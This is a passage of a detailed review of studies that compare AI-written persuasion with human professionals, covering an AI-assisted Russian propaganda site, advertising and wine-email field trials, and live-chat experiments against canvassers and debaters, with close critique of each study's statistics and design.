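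Wack and colleagues also report that the articles covered a greater variety of topics. They used a statistical model to sort each article's words into topics, then measured how evenly the article was spread across them. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though they call it almost double. The score measures the mixture of topics within an article more than the variety across the site. A site with a hundred articles on a hundred different subjects would score zero if each article covered only one topic. The change in sources is more direct evidence that the site's coverage became broader.

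### Were the rewritten articles less convincing?

To test this, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. They assigned 880 American adults, recruited on Prolific, to read an article from one period or the other. Participants then rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with the article's thesis and how credible they found the website.

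Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement compared with people who hadn't read them. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility was almost the same, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.513). The 95% confidence interval calculated from the P value extends about 0.036 either side of that difference, so any real difference in credibility between these two sets of articles is probably less than 0.05.

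The survey question was even more open to a demand effect than the one Goldstein and colleagues asked. Participants had to say how far they agreed "with the author of the piece", which reminded them of what they had just read.

This result is limited evidence about how models compare with human writers, because DC Weekly changed its sources at the same time as its writing method, and the articles from the two periods had different theses. The researchers randomly assigned readers to articles, but DC Weekly had not randomly chosen which stories to write with AI. In the GPT-3 experiment, the model's articles and the human-written ones covered the same six theses, so the topic couldn't explain the difference between them.

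Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model's rewriting makes a story 5 points less persuasive, but stories from the new sources are 5 points more persuasive to begin with. Both sets of articles would then be equally persuasive, and the loss from rewriting would be hidden. The opposite could also be true. The researchers chose articles on a single subject, which reduces the differences between sources but can't remove them. They could have separated the two effects by also showing participants the Fox News and Russian stories that the model rewrote.

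The earlier, human-written articles are also unusual, because DC Weekly's staff hadn't written them. The survey therefore compared other people's journalism with machine-written versions of different articles. In both periods, professionals elsewhere had supplied most of the facts and quotations.

The same problem affects the increase in output. The operators may have hired people, changed their software or received more money in September 2023, and the earlier fall in output could mean they were already reorganising the site. Wack and colleagues say they can't rule out other internal changes. In *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025), Wack also says that the results come from one campaign and don't apply to campaigns in other contexts.

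The study does offer evidence about how propagandists actually use a model. Laboratory researchers may write better prompts than a busy operator, or read the output more carefully. DC Weekly's operators carelessly published the model's notes, and the sampled articles still did about as well as the old ones.

The operators may have needed articles that looked genuine more than persuasive ones, however. They used DC Weekly to spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues think the ordinary articles served mainly to make the site look genuine. If so, those articles only had to look like news, and better writing would have helped little.

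This is close to what Stafford expected in 2024. He doubted that the effort of writing text limited propaganda, and predicted that the harm from AI would come from false identities and communities rather than from persuasive writing itself.

### Evidence from newer models

No direct repeat of the GPT-3 experiment with a newer model seems to have appeared by October 2026. Goldstein and colleagues expected later models to write propaganda at least as persuasive as GPT-3's. That seems very likely, since more than half of GPT-3's shortfall against the real propaganda came from two articles that missed the point, a mistake a current model would rarely make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes, from other experiments, that AI can match human experts at writing convincing static text. But if survey scores depend mainly on how clearly an article states its claim, a much better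 model might not score much higher than the propagandists.

Alvestad, Põldvere and colleagues (2025), in *Fakespeak in the Age of Large Language Models*, compared five newer models with human propagandists but did not test the texts on readers. They asked ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek, Le Chat and Falcon for more persuasive versions of 19 misleading news articles from before ChatGPT's release, and one researcher marked the persuasion techniques in each text. On average, all five models used more techniques than the human writers, especially emotionally loaded words, but with less variety. More techniques don't necessarily make a text more persuasive, and heavily loaded language could put readers off, a question the researchers leave to future work.

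Other recent studies examine how to detect and prevent machine-written propaganda. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) analyzes texts from CopyCop, a network of pro-Russian sites that look like news outlets, to establish whether AI wrote them and, if so, what kind of model was used. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) uses material from real Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations to test whether models will produce such content. Many of the safer models avoided political content altogether. Anyone who repeats the GPT-3 experiment would have to decide how to count refusals, because excluding them would measure only how well a model writes propaganda when it complies.

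## How does model-written advertising compare with the work of professional advertisers?

Commercial advertisers can count clicks and sales, so they have better evidence of whether a text works than propagandists or political consultants do. But few published tests use that evidence to compare a model with professional copywriters. In the main rating study, people slightly preferred GPT-4's texts to those of ten professionals. In three trials with real customers, a wine retailer earned about as much from model-written emails as from emails by its own writers. Many of the other field tests compare a model with another model, with template text, or with people who may not be professionals.

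### Ten professional writers and GPT-4

For *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, Zhang and Gosline (2023) recruited ten professionals from Accenture, a consulting firm that helped fund the research. The task was to write five advertisements for products such as an air fryer and an electric bike, and five messages for uncontroversial causes such as recycling and hand-washing, each in under 100 words. Accenture staff confirmed that all ten professionals had written this kind of text before.

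Each professional did two of these tasks, the first without a language model and the second after seeing GPT-4's text for that task, which they could edit or use as inspiration. GPT-4 got nearly the same instructions and did every task twice, once from scratch and once after seeing a professional's text. The researchers always used its first answer. This gave them 40 texts, ten from each of the four conditions.

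They then had 1,203 people rate the texts online. Some of these people did not know who had written the texts, and each person in this group rated ten texts of one kind. They imagined being the seller and said how satisfied they would be with each text, from 1 to 7, and how much of a $1,000 budget they would pay for it.

| Who wrote the text | Satisfaction | Typical price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 5.29 | $125 |
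| GPT-4, after seeing a professional's text | 5.23 | $128 |
| Professional alone | 4.93 | $100 |
| Professional, after seeing GPT-4's text | 4.95 | $99 |

(The researchers averaged the logarithms of the prices, which limits the influence of a few very high offers. The table converts those averages back into dollars.)

GPT-4 alone led the professionals by 0.36 points on satisfaction. The reported test statistic implies a 95% interval from about 0.24 to 0.48, which is probably too narrow. The researchers seem to have treated each person's ten ratings as independent, because the statistic is very large for groups of only about 100 people. Someone who is generous to one text is usually generous to the next, so ten ratings from one person contain less information than ten from different people. If the true intervals were twice as wide, the interval for GPT-4's lead on satisfaction would still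 exclude zero, but the interval for its lead on price would not.

The participants also rated quality from an odd point of view, since they were neither marketing managers nor shoppers. The researchers asked how interested people were in each product and how convinced they were by each campaign, but had no control group and took no baseline measurement.

### What changed when people knew the writer

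Another group of participants knew exactly how each text was produced. They rated the professionals' unaided texts 0.09 points higher than uninformed participants did, and would have paid about 20% more for them. Knowing that GPT-4 had written a text did not significantly change either measure. Zhang and Gosline conclude that people favour human work but are not averse to AI work. Among these informed participants, GPT-4 still led by about 0.2 points on satisfaction, but its lead in the price they would pay almost disappeared.

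The evidence that people favour only human work is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Participants also rated GPT-4's texts 0.08 points higher when they knew it had worked from a professional's text. That is nearly the same increase, although it was not significant.

People's indifference to AI authorship probably would not hold elsewhere, either. An AI label eliminated GPT-3's lead over the CDC's vaccine messages, and The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports a large drop in clicks for image advertisements labelled as AI-generated.

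### Emails that had to sell wine

The most realistic professional baseline is the ordinary work of three salaried writers at the online retailer Wine Access. The retailer emails about 27,000 subscribers twice a day, each time about a single wine. According to Chicago Booth Review's *AI Is Coming for the Marketing Department*, each email is 200 to 600 words long and takes roughly three hours to write.

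Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, and Ariel Xu, a doctoral student there, ran three two-week trials. They randomly assigned subscribers to receive emails written by the staff writers, written by a model, or drafted by a model and edited by a person. Each group had about 8,000 to 9,000 customers, who would have received about 28 emails.

For the first two trials, in 2024, the researchers trained a model on five years of the writers' most profitable emails and on artificial examples made with GPT-4. They had found ordinary ChatGPT useless for the job in December 2023, because it wrote in clichés and invented facts. By early 2025, they could use Claude with a simple prompt. In his slides, Dubé (2025), in *Marketing Analytics in the Age of AI*, projects the results over a year. The table shows gross profit compared with the staff writers' emails:

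| Trial | Model alone | Model with human editing |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, trained model | −$196,000 | −$393,000 |
| September–October 2024, trained model | −$254,000 | +$46,000 |
| February–March 2025, Claude | +$278,000 | +$315,000 |

These figures leave out the writers' pay of $375,000 a year. If the retailer saved all of it, the model would be more profitable in every trial, even the two where its emails earned less. Dubé's reported net profits therefore mostly reflect the writers' high pay.

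The slides give no margins of error for these differences, which are small for each customer. Claude's lead is about 40 cents per customer over two weeks, or roughly $3,200 across a group of 8,000, and a few people ordering by the case could produce a gap that size.

Chicago Booth Review reports a significant lead for Claude on the wines featured in the emails, with projected annual profits of about $5.5 million, compared with $5 million for the staff. That lead is larger than the $278,000 in the slides, perhaps because the slides also count other wines. If so, some of Claude's extra sales may have replaced sales of those other wines.

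The researchers designed the trials to help the retailer make a decision. In *LLMs and e-mail marketing Follow-up Study II*, the registration of the third trial, Dubé and Xu (2025) calculate that staff emails would have to earn 53 cents more per customer every two weeks to justify the writers' pay. They then work out how many customers they need to keep the risk of a costly wrong choice low. A trial sized this way may still be too small to show whose emails sell more.

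They also registered this trial about ten days after it started, so it wasn't truly preregistered. The first trial's registration, *LLMs and e-mail marketing* (2023), appeared before that trial began.

The models' emails appear to have sold roughly as much wine as the staff's. However, the trained model had learned from the writers' best work, so the first two trials partly compared the writers with an imitation of their own work. All three trials also involved only three writers and one retailer, whose subscribers already liked buying wine by email.

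### Field tests that leave out the copywriter

In a much larger experiment from Meta, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that suggests variations on an advertiser's text. The experiment did not compare the tool with professionals, though it is easy to mistake for such a comparison. The researchers trained a scoring model on pairs of old advertisements with the same picture but different words, to predict which text had received more clicks. They then trained a language model, AdLlama, through reinforcement learning, which meant having it write advertisements and adjusting it towards those that scored higher.

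For ten weeks in early 2024, the tool ran AdLlama for some of 34,849 American advertisers and an earlier model for the rest. Advertisers with AdLlama got clicks on about 3.3% of views, compared with about 3.1% for the others. This is a relative increase of 6.7%, with a 95% interval from under 1% to about 13%.

But the earlier model was also a language model, which Meta had trained to imitate a set of rewritten advertisements, so we can't tell from AdLlama's lead whether either model would beat a copywriter. Advertisers in both groups also wrote the original text themselves and chose which suggestions to use. Those with AdLlama created more variations, 19.9 on average compared with 16.8, and Facebook favours the variations that perform best. Part of the gain may have come from giving Facebook more texts to choose from.

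*LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) tested a model's search advertisements across 10,000 keywords, but compared them with template text.

Hunt and Kerr (2025) compared AI with human marketers in *The hybrid formula*. The marketers' texts were more cost-effective in 9 of 12 cases, but had the better click rate in only 5. Hunt and Kerr think this underlines the value of human creativity. But it's hard to conclude anything from 12 cases. If the two sides were equally good, a split of 9 to 3 or wider would still happen about 15% of the time.

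### Does it help if a professional edits the model's draft?

The evidence is mixed on whether professionals improve a model's text. In Zhang and Gosline's study, GPT-4's texts scored 5.29, while professionals who had those texts in front of them wrote texts that scored 4.95. In the first wine trial, edited emails did worst, although Dubé had predicted they would do best. In the next two trials, the edited emails earned more than both the staff's emails and the unedited ones.

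Chen and Chan (2024) used clicks on social media to study the same question. As *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) describes the experiment, experts and non-experts wrote advertisements without AI, from a model's draft, or with a model's feedback on their own text. Experts who started from a draft did worse than experts without AI, while non-experts who received feedback caught up with the experts. According to *Harnessing Abundance*, the experts did worse because the drafts tied them to generic first ideas. That could also explain why Accenture's writers gained so little from GPT-4's texts.

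The experiment had no condition in which the model worked alone, so it can't show whether the experts were better than the model. The experts may not have been working copywriters, since Jiang and colleagues list this study among experiments with crowdworkers.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) compared advertisements made by teams of one person and an AI with advertisements made by teams of two people. The advertisements ran on the social network X for 20 days and received 7,546 clicks from 4.9 million views, with no detectable difference in click rate between the two kinds of team. By contrast, *Applying Large Language Models to Sponsored Search Advertising* reports superior results for a specially adapted model with a human in the loop. Whether editing helps probably depends on the editor and the quality of the draft.

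### What a click can and can't measure

People who click on an advertisement usually don't know that they are in a study, so demand effects are unlikely. Clicks also depend on whether the advertisement attracts attention, which is part of an advertiser's job that surveys don't measure.

A click on an advertisement doesn't show that the person believed the text or wanted the product. A misleading headline can attract many people who leave at once, and a viewer who never clicks may still buy the product in a shop a week later. At a click rate of 3%, 97 of every 100 views leave no record of what the viewer thought. An attitude survey can detect whether the text put those viewers off.

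Clicks also can't measure a persuasive effect, because a control group sees no advertisement to click on. They only show which of two advertisements attracts more clicks. Purchases can be compared with those of a control group, since people can buy without seeing an advertisement. In the first wine trial, the retailer earned about half as much per customer from the 500 who received no emails as from those who received the staff's emails.

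Jiang and colleagues say that advertisers ultimately care about purchases, but that purchases are too rare to give a reliable signal. But more clicks may not bring lasting benefits. *Generative AI in Email Marketing* (2025) reports that AI revisions to a video game company's emails raised click rates by up to 20% in experiments with over a million users, while their effects on customer retention varied.

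Some studies use the word "click" for a survey answer. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), participants "clicked" by choosing a favourite advertisement from a set. The model's advertisements received 51.14% of these clicks and those by human experts received 48.86%. Each side had only two advertisements, and human experts made both the most popular and the least popular of the four.

### When two advertisements reach different people

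Click rates can also mislead because advertising platforms try to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond to it. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain that platforms do this even during an A/B test, the standard tool for comparing two advertisements. Even if the platform first divides its users at random, it still selects who in each half sees the advertisement, so the two audiences can differ in ways the advertiser can't detect. Braun and Schwartz call this divergent delivery.

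Suppose, with invented numbers, that frequent clickers click on 4% of the advertisements they see and everyone else clicks on 1%, whoever wrote the text. A few early clicks lead the platform to show the model's advertisement mainly to frequent clickers. They make up 70% of its audience, but only 40% of the audience for the copywriter's advertisement. The click rates are then:

- model: 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 1% = 3.1%
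- copywriter: 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.2%

The model's text seems 41% better, although each person was equally likely to click on either text. The copywriter's text could be 10% better with both kinds of people and still get a lower click rate, 2.4% against 3.1%. A larger sample wouldn't correct this, because the platform would still choose a different audience for each text.

Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues warn in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* that marketing researchers often overlook this lack of true random assignment. An advertiser who only wants more clicks on the same platform may not mind it, since the choice of audience is part of what the platform sells. But it matters to anyone who wants to know which text is more persuasive, and it could have affected the social media results in Chen and Chan's experiment and in Ju and Aral's.

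Meta's experiment avoids part of the problem because the researchers randomly assigned whole advertisers to a model. Giving advertisers AdLlama therefore caused the extra clicks, although some may have come from a change in who saw the advertisements. The wine trials avoid more of the problem because the researchers randomly assigned individual customers and the retailer, rather than a platform's algorithm, sent the emails.

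## Do models out-persuade professionals in live conversation?

In one large set of experiments, models changed people's opinions more than professional canvassers did in live typed conversations, and they raised more money for charity. Hackenburg and colleagues reported the results in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026, revised November 2026). Earlier comparisons used articles, emails and campaign videos, which can't answer a reader's objections as a canvasser can. But canvassers normally persuade people by speaking to them, not typing, and much of the models' advantage seems to come from how much text they can produce in a few minutes.

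The researchers ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, comprising 18,978 conversations. The 6,923 participants came from Prolific, and many had several conversations. When a participant arrived, software randomly assigned them to a human persuader, a persuasive model or the control group. The two sides took turns writing. Participants could leave after their second turn, and no conversation went beyond ten turns. In the three experiments on political opinions, a typical persuasive conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

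### Canvassers on political questions

Study 3 tested 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over their career. The researchers told them the issues a week in advance and offered prizes to the most persuasive.

The canvassers and the models argued for ten positions on British policy, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age, and banning social media for under-16s. Each position mentioned a drawback, such as the cost of the monarchy to taxpayers, so participants had a reason to disagree.

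The canvassers raised agreement by 6.9 points on a 0–100 scale compared with the control group (95% interval 5.4 to 8.5). The models raised it by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (interval 4.3 to 7.5). Their total effect was about 12.8 points, nearly twice the canvassers'.

These intervals are more trustworthy than the ones in the experiment with eight political consultants. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for some persuaders being better than others, so one or two weak canvassers are unlikely to have produced the gap. Dropout can't explain the gap either, because only 4.9% of participants left before giving their final opinion, and they did so at about the same rate whoever they were talking to.

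A bigger concern is that the canvassers may have had little experience arguing about policy. The researchers chose them partly because earlier field experiments had found that long conversations with canvassers can have lasting effects on political attitudes. But this firm raises money for charities, so someone who has asked 10,000 people for a donation may never have had to defend a higher pension age. A week's notice also gave them little time to learn ten policy debates.

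The models began with an advantage. The researchers instructed them to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best for changing attitudes in earlier chatbot experiments, whereas the canvassers came with habits they had learned in a different job.

### Canvassers raising money

Study 4 used a task more familiar to the canvassers. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from the firm, AppcoUK, and chose Save the Children as the charity because the firm had raised money for it from 2016 to 2023. Participants received a £1 bonus for taking part and could donate any amount of it after the conversation. The pay and prizes were the same as in Study 3.

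The researchers compared the professionals with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments. They told the model to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve. A typical conversation lasted five turns and ten minutes.

In the revised paper, the model raised the average donation from a £1 bonus by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The model's effect was therefore 3.2 times as large.

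The first version of the paper reported effects of 17.2 and 6.4 pence, a ratio of 2.7. Both versions report the same number of participants and conversations, so the higher ratio presumably comes from a change in the analysis rather than new evidence.

Both ratios are very imprecise. In the first version, the 95% interval for the canvassers' effect ran from zero to 12.8 pence. A model that raised 21 pence would be less than twice as effective as the canvassers if their true effect were 12 pence, but more than ten times as effective if it were 2 pence. The difference in pence is a better guide. In the first version it was 10.8 pence, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1, so the model's lead was very unlikely to be due to chance. More people donated after talking to the model, and those who did gave larger amounts.

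The sums were small, though, and the money was a bonus that participants had just earned. AppcoUK's team had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors for Save the Children, or about £36.50 per donor. Persuading a stranger to give that much is a different task from persuading someone to give up part of a £1 bonus, and canvassers may be much better at it. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the donation as real but low-stakes, and say results may differ for large or regular donations.

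Participants also rated how much their partner had used seven fundraising techniques, including helping them plan how to give and building up from small commitments to larger ones. In the first version's results, the model scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, although the researchers had told it to use only one. They conclude that AI is better at a broad range of techniques. But participants also rated the model as more enjoyable and more empathetic, and people who enjoy a conversation may rate everything about it highly. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of which technique produced the donations. They do make it less likely that the canvassers were warmer in a way that didn't show up in donations.

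### How the canvassers compared with other people

Other people took part in the political experiments, and the researchers selected, prepared and paid them differently. The effects below are differences from the control group, in points on the 0–100 scale.

| Human group | Selection and preparation | Pay | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Prolific workers, with no selection for skill | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the best tenth | 4.7 |
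| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations; one week's notice of the issues | £140 an hour, plus prizes | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople | Success in a four-round persuasion tournament | Same prizes as the canvassers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Success in major competitions; three weeks' notice, about eight hours of research and five practice conversations | Paid research, £1,000 bonuses | 8.3 |
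| Coached elite debaters | As above, plus a coaching tool | £1,000 bonuses | 9.7 |

The canvassers clearly weren't the most persuasive people in the project. Their interval of 5.4 to 8.5 includes the results for both the selected laypeople and the uncoached debaters, so the order of those three groups is uncertain. The tournament winners may have had an advantage because the researchers selected them for this task, typing to strangers on Prolific, while employers choose canvassers for how well they do in person.

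The 56 debaters included four world champions. In their practice conversations, they got used to the chat interface and to the kind of people who use Prolific, but nobody told them how persuasive they had been. They first received that feedback in Study 2, from a coaching tool. The tool let them review their results, practise against the AI that had beaten them, and see what the AI would have written at important moments.

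Even the coached debaters were about 3 points behind the models. The canvassers didn't get the coaching tool, so it's unclear how much it would have helped them. Canvassers in the street find out within minutes whether an approach has worked, because the other person either donates or walks away. In Study 3, however, they had to change answers on a 0–100 scale that they couldn't see.

A smaller study with a weaker model found AI and debaters more evenly matched. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, compete against 20 experienced debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which one side argues for a motion and the other against it. Five raters read each debate without knowing who had written which side, and chose a winner. The model won 51.2% of the time, which presumably means 256 of the 500 individual judgements,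 since it can't be a share of 100 debates. It ranked sixth out of 21 on average score. It scored higher than people for qualities such as clarity and confidence, but about the same for convincingness, evidence and originality. The raters were judging a debate between two other parties, so a win doesn't show that the model would have persuaded them in a conversation. Raters' own opinions did tend to move towards the side they chose, whether that was the model or a person, but someone who finds a case convincing will naturally both agree with it more and vote for it.

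### Slowing the models down

A model can write several paragraphs in seconds, while a person has to think and type. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues created a version of the AI that wrote about as much as a debater and took about as long. They call it Constrained AI, and tested it in Study 2 alongside the coached debaters. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers measured the elite debaters in Study 1. On average, a debater's message had 51 words and took 92 seconds to arrive.
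2. Software held back each of the AI's replies. The delay varied at random around the debaters' average, because a reply after exactly 92 seconds every time would have looked mechanical.
3. The researchers instructed the models to write messages of about the right length. This didn't work well enough, since some models regularly wrote too much and others too little.
4. They therefore gave each model a new target every day, to correct for its earlier errors.

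The formula for the daily target was:

target = (51 − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of planned conversations that the researchers had already collected, and M is the model's average message length so far. If a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the conversations, its new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words. Meeting that target in the remaining conversations would bring its overall average to 51.

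This matches the average length but not the length of each message. A model could write messages that are too long in the first week and too short in the last, and still average 51 words.

With these limits, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.6), which passes an equivalence test with bounds of ±2 points.

The slowed and fast models differed only in these limits, so the limits must have caused the loss of about 3 points. It's harder to say why they had this effect. The slowed models made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the fast ones. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well the partner understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points.

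The researchers think the models are more persuasive because they give more information. Across the groups of people and models in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers counted claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 claims to 20 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. When they adjusted for the number of claims in each conversation, they found no clear difference between people and AI.

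This is plausible, but the evidence is partly correlational. A word limit removes examples, reassurance and answers to side questions as well as facts, and the researchers imposed the delay together with the word limit. Testing long messages without facts, or short messages without a delay, would separate these explanations.

Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to check claims against web searches. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Professionals may hold back claims that a model would make, because a canvasser who invents a statistic about a charity can get their employer into trouble.

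It's also uncertain whether volume explains why the model in Study 4 raised more money, because the study didn't include a slowed model. In petition experiments by many of the same researchers, conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act.

### Which comparison is fair?

In issue 462 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Jack Clark (2026) calls the limits that bring people level with AI "artificial constraints". Clark co-founded Anthropic, which made two of the models in these experiments, but he has a point. A charity that uses a chatbot to answer messages on its website has no reason to make visitors wait a minute and a half for 51 words. The comparison without limits is the right one for judging whether a model or a canvasser would raise more money in that chat window.

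The constrained comparison is a better test of whether models choose more persuasive arguments or simply fit in more of them. It suggests that, word for word, the models were about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who are among the world's best. That is still impressive, but it gives much less reason to expect a large lead where extra text doesn't help, such as in a leaflet with a fixed word limit or a conversation on a doorstep.

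The limits weren't entirely fair to the models, though. The researchers had told the models to persuade with information, which is harder in 51 words, and they don't describe designing a separate strategy for short messages. A model with instructions suited to its limits might have beaten the debaters.

The experiment still favoured AI in other ways. The persuaders couldn't type while their partner was writing, when many people would draft their next point, and the ban on pasting may have slowed them further. The debaters' 92 seconds therefore partly reflect the platform's rules.

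The slowed models were never tested against the canvassers, the comparison that matters most here. An indirect comparison is possible because the positions, outcome measure and type of control group were the same. The slowed models tied with the coached debaters, whose effect was 9.7 points, while the canvassers' effect was 6.9 points. This suggests that even a slowed model would beat the canvassers by almost 3 points on political questions. But these figures come from different studies with different participants, and the drop in the tuition advertisement's effect within five months shows how inaccurate such a comparison can be. It is also unclear whether the canvassers wrote as much as the debaters. If their messages were shorter, limits on the models based on canvassers would have been stricter.

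### What participants knew about their partner

The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a model. They also didn't ask participants to guess, because most had several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. Participants did rate how human their partner seemed, and the slowed models scored 7.5 points higher than the fast ones. Some participants probably suspected that the fast partners were models, because they replied with paragraphs within seconds.

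In real life, people usually know when they are talking to a canvasser, and a responsible charity would tell them when they are talking to a chatbot. The experiment does not show how people would respond if they knew. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports that people were more critical of arguments in a debate when they knew or suspected that AI was involved. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

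Participants' uncertainty about whether they were talking to a person could also have hurt the canvassers. Many people find it awkward to refuse a person who asks for money, which helps fundraisers, but they have less reason to feel awkward if they think the request may come from a computer. The canvassers may therefore have lost some of the advantage of being human, with no similar loss for the models. An experiment that truthfully told participants whether they were talking to a person or a model would show how much this mattered.

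### Typed text and spoken conversation

The paper's title refers only to text-based dialogue, but its original conclusion was that AI is a more capable "conversational persuader" than the best experts the researchers could recruit. In the revised version, the researchers limit the conclusion to "text-based conversation" and to the experts they tested. The narrower conclusion is better because speech would remove much of the models' speed advantage. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, a canvasser could say 230 words in the 92 seconds a debater needed to write 51, and a talking model would have to slow down to a pace people can follow.

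Canvassers can also see a face or hear hesitation, and adjust before the other person says no. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that this would change the result much. They cite research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and an experiment in which skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. But people watched the political videos without replying, and neither finding comes from a test of whether canvassers are more persuasive when talking than when typing. The best test would compare the same canvassers doing both.

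*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), however, found that AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers at getting a consumer lender's borrowers to repay after a missed payment. The study used a randomised experiment among other methods. When people took over from AI six days after the missed payment, much of the gap closed, but not all. A year later, borrowers whom AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss other payments.

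Debt collectors are also professional persuaders, and the borrowers had far more at stake than a £1 bonus. That makes the result an important counterexample, though it doesn't show that current models would lose on the phone. The paper dates from March 2025, so its AI callers are older than most of the models the canvassers faced. Debt may also be a special case, because people may feel ashamed to break a promise to a person but not to a machine. That shame probably matters less when someone is deciding whether the UK should keep the monarchy.

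The canvasser experiments have other limits besides the absence of speech. All the canvassers came from one firm, whose recruitment and training may differ from those of its competitors, and none were political canvassers. The issues were British, and the participants were paid volunteers who spoke fluent English. The researchers also note that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts, such as a local doctor or a colleague from the same union.

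The researchers have published their data and code, so outsiders can check the statistics but can read only 24 example transcripts of the conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that funded the work, doesn't allow the rest to be shared, because many contain personal data and people could use them to train more persuasive models. These are good reasons, but without the other transcripts it's hard to judge whether the canvassers argued well and lost, or struggled with an unfamiliar task.

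### Paid attention and lasting effects

The experiments removed one of the hardest parts of a canvasser's job, getting a stranger to stop and listen. Prolific participants earned about £12 an hour and typically spent ten to 14 minutes in conversation with a person or model. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that such long conversations would be hard to reproduce outside a paid study. A canvasser who is good at getting people to stop could raise more money in a day than a chatbot that is more persuasive once a conversation has begun.

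Several writers expect the models' lead to shrink or disappear outside experiments for reasons like this. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than demonstrating it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI probably doesn't yet beat professionals outside the lab. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and concludes from a lack of evidence that persuasion in studies does not translate into real-world persuasion. That conclusion is too strong, since few people have run the kind of field experiment that would detect real-world persuasion. The debt-collection study is a better argument for caution because it measured what people did, but it didn't test current models.

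The effects of both AI and human persuaders on opinion had also faded substantially by September 2026, when the researchers invited everyone back for a follow-up survey. This was about five months after the conversations with canvassers and ten months after the first two experiments. The follow-up wasn't preregistered, and the people who responded may differ from those who didn't.

Participants from the donation experiment received another £1 in the follow-up and could again give some of it to Save the Children. The earlier conversations no longer had a detectable effect. A charity keeps a single donation even if the donor's enthusiasm fades, but many charities depend on monthly donations, and a donor who signs up for those after a persuasive chat can cancel a few weeks later.

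## Does a professional baseline give a different answer from a crowdworker baseline?

The choice of baseline matters only if professionals persuade better than the lay people who usually take their place. In the live-chat experiments, professional canvassers did only a little better, moving opinion by 6.9 points compared with 4.7 for randomly recruited lay people. There is little other evidence that professionals have a special skill. Models' results against lay people also look similar to their results against professionals, but the studies differ in so many ways that this could hide a real difference.

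### Can professionals tell which messages work?

Campaigns pay consultants partly for their judgement of what will persuade voters. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested that judgement on 172 messages about 21 political issues. They used a survey experiment with 67,215 observations to measure how much each message changed opinion, then asked 1,524 practitioners to predict the results. The practitioners worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

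The researchers gave the same task to 21,247 members of the public. Both the practitioners and the public did barely better than chance, according to the abstract quoted in The Democratic Strategist's *Predicting Success of Political Messages Is a Challenge*. The public expected the messages to have much larger effects than they did. Once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's, and even highly experienced practitioners did no better. About 72% of the practitioners were Democrats, according to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*, so the study is less informative about Republican professionals.

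This doesn't directly test whether professionals can persuade, because the practitioners only judged finished messages, and someone can write well without knowing which of two good drafts will do better. If most of the messages had similar effects, even an excellent judge would have struggled to tell them apart. But the finding does cast doubt on professionals' supposed ability to pick their best draft. A consultant who writes three versions and submits their favourite may do little better than one who picks at random.

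Another forecasting study, *Politicizing mask-wearing*, found more favourable results for professionals. In it, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and lay people predicted how well seven messages would encourage Americans to wear masks, compared with a baseline message. Academics and practitioners were more accurate than lay people, though all three groups overestimated the effects.

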